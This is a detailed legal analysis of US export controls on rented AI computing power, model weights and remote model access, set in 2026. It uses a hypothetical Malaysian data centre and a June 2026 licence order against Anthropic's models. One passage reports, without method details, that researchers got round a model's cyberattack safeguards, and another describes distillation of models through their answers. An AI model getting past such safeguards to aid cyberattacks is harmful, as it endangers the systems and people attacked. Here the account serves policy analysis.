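Suppose a server maker wants to ship 50 racks to an operator in Frankfurt. BIS expects the server maker to find out how the operator checks its own customers, and to be able to give BIS that information. The server maker must therefore learn about people it has no contract with. If the operator refuses to answer, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. The operator has to ask its customers the same questions.

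A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer in writing that later giving restricted companies access above the threshold will need BIS's authorisation. As Jones Day explains, the notice makes clear that the data centre itself would have to get the licence. The Malaysian company received no such notice because it bought its chips in 2024, but this matters little in the example, since the company knows who its customer is.

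BIS can also tell a particular company, by letter or by changing the regulations, that certain shipments need a licence because of the risk that the chips will end up serving restricted companies. The company then needs a licence for those shipments regardless of what it knew before.

None of the EAR's licence exceptions applies. BIS decides applications to rent out chips case by case, but if the Singapore firm tried to buy the 1,000 H100s, BIS would presume that it should refuse. The Malaysian company might therefore get permission to rent the chips to a customer it probably couldn't sell them to.

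Lawyers expect the duties to spread through contracts. Katten recommends that data centres forbid resale of computing power to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises lenders to treat a breach as grounds for default, so an operator may face a greater risk from its bank than from BIS.

### Services that were already running

The Malaysian company signed its customer after the rule took effect, so it needs a licence before the service starts. BIS gave data centres that were already supplying a significant amount of computing power to restricted companies 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the text, having applied by then is not enough.

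The legal basis for this deadline is weak. An operator that keeps serving the same customers with the same chips has made no new export and, on BIS's own theory, no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS also didn't define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

The stated penalty fits the weak basis. BIS threatens future restrictions on operators that miss the deadline, which suggests they are more likely to have trouble buying new chips than to be fined for running the ones they have. That may be enough to make an operator that plans to expand comply.

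### The 50 per cent test

The 2023 "for an entity" requirement in section 744.23 creates a different risk for existing services. In November 2026, BIS interpreted it to cover a restricted company that is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

This test depends on a customer's share, so it has no minimum size. The cases below assume that BIS measures that share against everything at the site.

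| H100s at the site | Rented to one restricted company | TPP rented | Share of site | Licence under 744.24? | Licence under BIS's reading of 744.23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 700 | 11.1 million | 28% | No | No |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 40% | Yes | No |
| 2,500 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 200 | 3.2 million | 67% | No | Yes |

The second row shows the Malaysian company's deal. It covers well under 50 per cent of the site, and the company could also get below the new rule's threshold by renting out 757 chips instead of 1,000.

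But the 50 per cent test may not apply to the whole site. WilmerHale and Katten both apply it to a data centre's capacity, while Steptoe describes the test as whether a restricted company is the exclusive or primary user of "the item". Steptoe also doubts whether "bare-metal" rentals, in which the customer gets a whole physical server to itself, can continue. If the item is the server, the Singapore firm would be the only user of each of the 125 servers that hold its 1,000 chips. Its 40 per cent share of the site wouldn't matter then, and cutting the order to 757 chips wouldn't help.

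Lawyers call BIS's reading retroactive because BIS announced it in 2026 and applies it to deals going back to 2023. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. During those three years, a company looking for guidance would have found the advisory opinions and a regulation that didn't mention renting. BIS then published a new rule on renting, which would have been less necessary if the old rule already covered the largest customers.

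BIS can answer that the advisory opinions were about the service, while section 744.23 is about why someone ships the hardware. If an operator orders 2,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to use all of them for five years, it is fair to say that the operator bought them "for" that company. This reading is strongest where the customer was lined up before the chips shipped, and much weaker where the operator bought chips for general use and found its Chinese customer a year later. But no company could have worked out from the word "for" alone that 51 per cent was too much and 49 per cent was acceptable.

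The dispute already affects companies deciding whether to report themselves, as BIS has advised. Self-disclosure usually brings a lighter penalty, but here it would also mean accepting BIS's reading, which could apply to several years of revenue. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

### Computing power rented inside the United States

The Singapore firm could instead rent its 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Texas. Section 744.24 would not apply, because it requires a licence for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the chips would never leave the United States. BIS also refers throughout to foreign data centres. Other American laws, such as the sanctions on Iran, still rule out some customers.

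An American data centre can take on a customer for whom its Malaysian competitor needs a licence, because BIS controlled the movement and use of chips abroad. A control on renting out computing power could have covered both places. The difference is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, since a model trained in Texas is as good as one trained in Johor. But the government has more control over a data centre on its own territory, where it can demand records from the operator or order it to cut a customer off.

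## Working out whether model weights are covered

Once the Singapore firm has trained a model in Johor, it can send the weights to its parent in Beijing over the internet. The Malaysian company's lawyer wants to know whether US law covers those weights. In December 2026 it very probably doesn't, but the EAR still contained the unenforced control on closed-model weights until 19 November. That is the only general control on weights the US has had so far, and a new one could reuse much of it.

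### The AI Diffusion Rule

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes it as the first export control on AI models.

The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS expected the next generation of models to make it easier to build weapons and attack computer networks. It noted that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily, and that a single leak can't be undone. But it wanted foreign customers to keep using American models. It therefore controlled where companies could keep the weights and the largest groups of chips, and put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

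For chips, BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including France, Japan and Taiwan, could still buy them without a licence in those countries if they made certain promises. Macau and the D:5 countries stayed under the existing near-ban. For all other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, BIS capped licensed shipments at 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. It could double the cap for a government that gave Washington security assurances. A data-centre company that passed a security review could have up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027.

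### Which models the control covered

BIS created a code on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. An operation is roughly one multiplication or addition, and an H100 can do about 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The Singapore firm's 1,000 chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach the threshold, so a model it trained from scratch would almost certainly have been too small to be covered.

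BIS explained how to count training operations. In a very simple model, each weight takes two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when training adjusts the weight. The total is six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of data. By the same arithmetic, a model that uses a trillion weights on every token (a word or part of a word) reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but gathering the data does not.

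A developer couldn't get under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's output. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data. If that model's weights were also private, it had to add the operations spent on training the model. If a company spent 3 × 10^25 operations on a new model, mostly using text from its own private model, which had taken 2 × 10^26 to train, the count for the new model would be 2.3 × 10^26 plus the operations spent on generating the text.

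Two exclusions removed many models from the control. The first was for published weights. The EAR generally treats technology as "published", and so outside the rules, once its owner has made it public without restricting further sharing. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that whether an open model qualifies can depend on its licence terms. For example, a developer that lets anyone download a model but forbids them to share the file may not have published it in this sense.

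An American company could put its weights on a public website open to the whole world, including China, but needed permission to send them privately to a bank in Singapore. BIS accepted this because small companies and safety researchers depend on open models, and because the best open models were weaker than the best private ones at the time. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

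The second exclusion was for private models weaker than the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal them. BIS measured this in operations too. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. Private models trained with fewer were not controlled, and the threshold would rise as open models improved.

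### Fine-tuning an open model

Suppose a firm takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, adds 1.5 × 10^25 of its own and keeps the result private. The total is 2.15 × 10^26, more than twice the threshold. If the open model is the best available and matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations, the exclusion for weaker models doesn't apply either.

But BIS also left a private model fine-tuned from published weights outside the control unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two limits: 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model, which here is 5 × 10^25. The firm has used less than a third of that, so the control did not cover its weights.

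Mondaq gives the allowance as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, while BIS's own explanation of the rule gives it as 2 × 10^25 or 25 per cent. Only the figures in the control list had legal force, although the firm would have been within its allowance under any of these versions. The published rule's 10 per cent test applies only to training on another model's output.

### Models trained abroad

BIS also wrote a direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l). It covered a model in 4E091 trained outside the United States if the chips or servers used to train it were advanced computing items subject to the EAR. BIS in effect treated the weights as a product of that hardware. If American tools helped to make chips in Taiwan, and those chips were used to train such a model in another country, US jurisdiction extended to the chips and then to the weights, even if no American took part in the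 training.

For example, a French firm might have trained a private model in France with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 35,000 H100s running at full speed for 100 days. A cluster that large would almost certainly include chips subject to the EAR, because the Diffusion Rule also extended the advanced computing rule worldwide. If no open model had been trained with nearly as many operations, the firm's weights would have been in 4E091 and subject to the EAR.

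The French firm needed no licence to keep the weights where it had made them. Copying them to a server in Singapore was a reexport, and BIS required a licence to reexport them to any destination. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, includes an exception, but the firm could use it only if the recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. The weights could then go anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided the building where the recipient stored them met American security standards.

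| Who received the French firm's weights | Where | Result under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its own subsidiary | Singapore | No licence, if the storage was secure enough |
| A German company | Germany | No licence, on the same condition |
| A Singaporean bank | Singapore | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| The Singaporean bank's branch | Germany | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

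BIS's security conditions required companies to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and to work out how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could copy the whole model through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully checked interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home internet connection.

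### How the control ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its requirements, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency objected to the burden on industry and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had given "second-tier" status, according to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS had published two versions of its announcement, one stating that it had "announced" the rescission and the other that it had "initiated" it. The Commerce Department later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the second version was correct and the announcement had only begun the repeal process. It argued that Congress therefore had nothing final to review, relying on a test that courts use to decide whether someone can sue over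 an agency's action.

GAO rejected that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) because a company's right to sue is separate from Congress's right to review rules. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, but found that the order to staff not to enforce the rule was final, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or set out further steps. GAO based its finding that the announcement was itself a rule on that order.

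According to Pillsbury (2026), the Diffusion Rule was still in effect "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". A company that copied covered weights to a Singaporean customer in March 2026 without a licence would have broken the regulation as written, and would have had only a press release to rely on. BIS first acknowledged its non-enforcement policy in the Federal Register in July 2026, in its rule on the United Arab Emirates, and only for chips, as Mondaq notes.

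In February 2026, BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in March. The remote-access rule revoked the controls on weights in November, according to Legal 500, and did not replace them with new ones.

### What still covers weights

Private weights made in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they no longer have their own code on the control list. Their owner needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Cuba, to a company on the Entity List, or for certain military and weapons uses, but not to send them to most other recipients. Published weights remain outside the EAR because that exclusion is older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS left it in place. If the government tried to stop a developer from publishing, it would face free speech claims in court.

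A specialised model might fall under another code. If a company trained one on a chip factory's secret settings, for instance, BIS could argue that its weights contain controlled chipmaking technology.

It is less clear what happens when an American developer gives weights to a foreign employee in California. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and BIS classified weights as technology in 4E091. If weights are technology, giving the employee a copy is a deemed export. But the deemed export rule covers source code and not compiled code, and weights resemble compiled code in that people can run them but not usefully read them. The question rarely matters while weights have no entry of their own on the control list, because few employees would need a licence, but it would matter a great deal if BIS put them back on the list. The Diffusion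 Rule avoided the problem for most AI companies by exempting permanent employees, though not short-term contractors, of firms based in the United States or an allied country.

BIS can also act without issuing a rule. The letter it used against Anthropic in June 2026 was about access to the company's models, but a similar letter could require a licence for one developer's weights.

To get H200-class chips, Chinese cloud companies must make a promise about the weights trained on them, whether or not those weights are subject to the EAR. The promise applies only to chips sold under the January 2026 policy, so it doesn't bind the Malaysian company.

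In May 2025 BIS issued a broader warning that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models for companies based in China or another embargoed country and the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

The Singapore firm's weights would come from Malaysia, and the direct product rule for weights ended along with the classification code it depended on. Sending them to Beijing therefore probably needs no American licence, though renting the chips used to make them does need one. BIS could require a promise about the weights as a condition of that licence, as it did for the H200s.

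The direct product rule for Huawei also covers the output of foreign plants that use American equipment, so weights made for Huawei could be subject to the EAR even now if a data centre counts as a "plant" under that rule too. But BIS described chips and servers as plant equipment only "under this FDPR", meaning the rule for weights, and it would hardly have needed a special rule if the older ones already applied.

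### Whether training compute is a good test

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can find out before training whether the weights will need a licence and where it can safely train, because companies set a budget for computing power before a large training run. Anthropic had no such warning before the June 2026 letter, which came days after it had released its models. The public had no criteria for predicting which model would be next.

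BIS also had some evidence that the number of operations is a fair stand-in for a model's ability. Researchers generally agree that, for a given model design, more computing power produces a better model. But designs improve, and BIS itself observed that private developers had secret methods that got more ability out of the same computing power. Its exclusion for weaker models did not account for these methods.

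Suppose that matching the best open model would take 2 × 10^26 operations. A private developer with better methods might beat that model with 1.5 × 10^26 and could then export its weights anywhere without a licence. A less efficient developer might use 3 × 10^26 on a worse model and need a licence, even though its model would be less dangerous.

Open models have also caught up quickly. In May 2026, an evaluation body at NIST, the US standards agency, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, according to Mondaq. In July it judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the same month and beat the newest American models on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to release the model's weights.

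A control on weights may still be useful despite these results. BIS wanted time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread, and never expected to stop abilities from spreading for good. Six or eight months may be enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find. But when BIS set its chip caps for approved data-centre companies, it aimed to keep those companies about 12 months behind the leaders. Anyone could download a Chinese model that was closer than that, and no American control on private weights could have prevented it. American developers would have had to get licences to protect a lead that Chinese releases kept shortening.

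BIS promised in 2025 to consider better measures of ability as they appeared, and NIST's comparisons are one candidate. But testers can examine a model only after its developer has trained it, and by then copies of the weights may already be in several countries. The government would probably do better to use computing power first, to decide which models to test and how securely developers must store them in the meantime. It could then use the test results to decide which weights need a licence.

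## Working out whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

Instead of acquiring chips or weights, the Singapore firm could open an account with an American AI company and send its questions to a model running on servers in Virginia. The weights would stay in Virginia, and only text would go back and forth. BIS's old advice on cloud services implies that this is not an export, so in May 2026 a lawyer would have told the firm that nobody needed a licence.

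In June the Commerce Department acted as if using a model over the internet were an export. For 18 days it required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, then withdrew the requirement. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

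### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could sign up for it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

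A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company incorporated outside the United States. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a Brazilian student in Boston was covered too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they logged in, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting both models off for everyone. It left its other models running.

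The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

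Anthropic agrees that Amazon researchers got the model to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models already on the market could do the same work. Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops the method more than 99 per cent of the time. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't check its account. The dispute matters for whether the order was proportionate, but even a danger as grave as Sacks described would not affect whether a login counts as an export.

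On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 partners, all American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The partners' American staff in the United States had never needed a licence, so the exemption mattered legally for the foreign staff. A company on the list could now give Mythos 5 to its whole security team without checking nationality. Lutnick left Fable 5 out and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

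Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, under an understanding with the government instead of a licence requirement.

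### How an is-informed letter works

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also tell one company, privately and in writing, that particular exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. The requirement starts when the company receives the letter and doesn't apply to competitors, even if they sell much the same thing. BIS doesn't ask for public comments first. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that it also doesn't need the formal sign-off from other departments that it seeks on licence applications.

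Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send its best data-centre chips to China, and it published the chip controls six weeks later.

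Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the published limits for China. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders that it could no longer use.

Nobody doubted that an H20 was an item or that shipping one to Shanghai was an export, so the government only had to add a licence requirement to a transaction that the EAR already covered. But a licence requirement for exports of Fable 5 could affect ordinary users only if their use of the model counted as an export.

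The provisions that Lutnick cited don't settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military-intelligence services. Both apply to exports, reexports and transfers, but neither changes what counts as an export. Commerce therefore had to rely on the ordinary definitions, under which a person exports by sending an item out of the United States or by releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside it.

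### Is a model "technology"?

Information counts as technology only if it is necessary for making or using some other item, as an etching recipe is for making chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The firm also notes that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

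Commerce could have called the model software instead, but weights resemble compiled code, which the deemed export rule leaves out.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* thinks it unlikely that Commerce could have avoided all this by putting the models on the control list, on the grounds that the Trump administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule and its code for weights. But that code, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June, although BIS was not enforcing it and Lutnick did not rely on it. Mayer Brown suggests another code, 0Y521, which BIS uses as a holding category for new technologies it wants to control quickly.

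A classification code would have made it clearer that the models were controlled items, but it would not have made using them over the internet an export. BIS had the H100 chip on its control list for years while still advising that renting out computing power was not an export.

Harvard Law Review also says Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful because, although Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, it never let any of them have a copy or pass one on.

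### Is a reply from a model a "release"?

Technology is released when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. A 2016 BIS rule explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having "potential access" to technology. For example, if a foreign employee has a password to a folder of controlled drawings but never opens the folder, the company has not released the drawings.

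A Fable 5 user has less access to the technology than that employee. Customers can't open the weights file with their passwords, and the model's replies show neither its weights nor its design. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model. The 2016 explanation doesn't cover everything, because BIS was thinking of people looking at things that already existed, and a model writes something new for each user. But it counts heavily against treating the ability to question a model as receiving it.

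The EAR's exclusion of compiled programs (object code) supports the same conclusion. A French intern in Texas may run a program even if her employer would need a licence to show her the program's source code. BIS accepts this although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the compiled program.

The exclusion applies only to foreigners inside the United States, so sending the same compiled program to France is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent an item out of the country. Anthropic sent them text and kept the program and the weights on the servers.

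Anthropic could have read the letter as limiting only the transfer of weights, but its broader reading is understandable because the letter included criminal penalties and the company had 90 minutes to decide. Lutnick's second letter also suggests that he meant to restrict online use, because he wrote of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, which they used as an online service.

### Controlling the answers one by one

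A model's reply can still contain controlled technology. If a model worked out unpublished settings for an advanced chipmaking machine and sent them to an engineer in Shenzhen, that would be an export, just as if an American engineer had emailed them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) applies this idea to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that the definition of technology arguably covers answers that someone could use to develop or operate tools for cyberattacks.

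Treating the model's answer as the export avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives it. But Lutnick's letter was about the models, and he didn't name any kind of answer or the controlled items that such answers would help to make. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so a ban on all use would again control potential access.

The control list also covers technology used to build intrusion tools, but BIS excluded information that people exchange to report and fix security flaws. That exclusion would probably cover much of what a security team asks a model for. Most other users don't ask about anything close to a controlled subject.

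| What happens | What the foreigner receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a customer's server in Singapore | The weights | Yes |
| A Canadian engineer in California opens the weights | The weights | Yes, if they are technology |
| A Singapore firm asks a model for a marketing plan | Ordinary text | Very probably not |
| An engineer in Shenzhen gets unpublished settings for a controlled chipmaking machine | Controlled technology | Yes, but only that answer |
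| A French intern in Texas runs a compiled program | The use of the program | No |

A government lawyer could reply that nobody can review millions of answers a day, so the only workable control is on the model. Rozenshtein makes a version of this point, arguing that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, on the ground that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. That is a reasonable argument for giving the government such a power. But BIS requires American engineers to get a licence only for the calls from abroad in which they would give away a controlled process, not for every call in which they might.

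### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce could also have argued that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities in this way.

A model distilled from another model's replies is a different model with its own weights, though it may be nearly as good at the tasks it learned. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Both are laborious, and if BIS doesn't treat a compiled program as a release of its source code, it is hard to see why a reply should count as a release of the model.

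BIS had already dealt with distillation in the Diffusion Rule through its count of training operations, without treating a model's answers as exports.

Distillation also requires a great many answers from the model. The risk of it might justify limiting how much one customer can ask, or checking customers who send questions in bulk, but it doesn't justify the licence a nurse in Toronto needed to ask Fable 5 a single question.

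### A worldwide ban under a rule about named countries

Section 744.22 covers the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members ask Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, among other things.

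Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign spies, but calls a licence requirement for everyone on those grounds unprecedented. The best argument for the requirement is the risk of diversion. A Russian agency would use a front company in Dubai or a stolen password in Lisbon instead of opening an account in its own name, and a ban on Russian customers would miss both. According to Semafor, US officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

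BIS does require licences for friendly countries when it fears diversion, as it did for Malaysia and four other countries in its November 2026 rule. But it named those countries, explained why it chose them, and considers applications case by case. Nothing in the June letter connected a Danish hospital, or a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's offices, to any country's military intelligence.

Another part of the EAR, Section 744.6, would have suited an online service better, but Lutnick didn't cite it. It restricts what Americans may do to support the same military-intelligence services, and support includes providing a service even if no item changes hands. Commerce could have used it to forbid Anthropic to serve such users without arguing that a model's reply is a release. Commerce would still have had to connect the users it cut off to a listed military-intelligence service.

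### How far the lawyers disagree

Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review disagree less than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", while Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was comparing the order with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. He finds the case for controlling weights strong and the case for controlling some answers arguable. The June order needed remote use of a model to count as an export, which he thinks is "far from clear".

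Mayer Brown reaches a similar view on different grounds, relying on the cloud advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website, and on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The House would seem to have had little reason to pass the Act if BIS already had power over remote access.

BIS's later conduct is also evidence. Its November rule controlled rented computing power through the chips and did not declare a login to be an export. WilmerHale quotes BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so it may not reflect the views of BIS's own lawyers. Still, the government could have adopted the June theory in a published rule and chose a different approach.

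The theory behind the June letter is therefore probably wrong for ordinary users, but it is much stronger for people who can access the weights. It may also be right for particular answers the model gives.

### Sanctions law as another route

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, works under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets the government block many kinds of dealings with foreigners, not only exports. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. Sanctions would be a firmer basis than the EAR for cutting off a named Chinese company or a whole embargoed country from an AI model.

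They would be a poor basis for the June order. The first Trump administration designed Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, for foreign technology coming into the United States. It also requires the government to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries, and a ban on all foreigners skips that step. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

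IEEPA also has an exemption that ECRA lacks, the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly on this ground, because users share videos and other informational material through the app. Legion, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, has argued that the exemption also protects Fable 5.

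OFAC has long read the exemption for informational material as covering only material that already exists when the deal takes place. A model's answers look like informational material, since they are mostly text, but the model writes them after the customer asks. A court might find this distinction artificial, since people also commission articles and films. If the court accepted the distinction, an encyclopaedia would get more protection than a chatbot that gave the same explanation.

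None of this would have helped Commerce, because weaknesses in the exemption don't give it more authority under the Export Control Reform Act. A Harvard Law Review piece questions whether OFAC's broad reading of "transaction" can be carried over to the word "release" in Commerce's rules.

### Foreign employees of American laboratories

AI companies' staff face a greater risk from these controls than customers do, because some staff work directly with the weights. Commerce could apply the controls to those staff by treating weights as technology, without having to argue that a model's replies are also controlled.

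The deemed export rule normally distinguishes between nationalities, and an engineer from India who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The June letter removed these distinctions for two models overnight, so a British researcher was treated the same as a Russian one.

Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the people a company needs to repair its safeguards. In the longer run, it would make hiring foreign researchers harder for American companies. The original letter made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

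Before that letter, officials had already suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the ban out of the President's June executive order on AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter instead told security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting their staff.

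Before releasing a model, laboratories test whether it will help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a network. If the model gives a detailed and correct answer, the employee running the test could receive controlled technology, even if BIS never lists the model. A laboratory may therefore need to know its testers' nationalities and consider, before a test starts, whether it needs a licence.

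American companies that only use the models have a milder version of the same problem. HSF Kramer notes that multinational teams may not be able to share a tool with foreign colleagues, including those in the same office. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, which would make a narrower shutdown both possible and easier to order next time.

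### The Singapore firm's login in December 2026

No general rule now requires a licence to use an American model over the internet, since the November rule covers remote use of chips, not models. The Singapore firm can therefore very probably use one without anyone needing a licence, unless it asks for controlled technology or falls under sanctions or the Entity List. The model's provider may still refuse service under its own terms. Anthropic, for instance, has refused since September 2025 to serve companies more than 50 per cent owned from China.

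The threat of another letter also remains. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could restrict the spread of a developer's models if it ignored the voluntary review process in the President's June order, and that companies now knew this. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. By mid-October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

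Developers may go along with such requests even where the legal basis is weak. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request and with no published licence requirement.

The Singapore firm's risk is mainly commercial. A licence requirement like the June one falls on the American developer, so the firm would be unlikely to be penalised for its own logins unless it lied about its identity to get access. But it could lose the service within hours, and it could not apply for the licence itself if the developer chose not to.

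## Checking that Congress authorised the reach

BIS has only the powers that Congress gave it. The Malaysian company could therefore accept that the EAR covers its rental to the Singapore firm and still argue that BIS had no authority to write that rule. To test the argument, its lawyer has to read ECRA and first determine whether it applies outside the United States.

### How courts decide whether a statute applies abroad

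American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This is called the presumption against extraterritoriality. The Supreme Court gave it its modern form in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, blaming their losses on fraud at the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Court later divided the test into two steps in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016).

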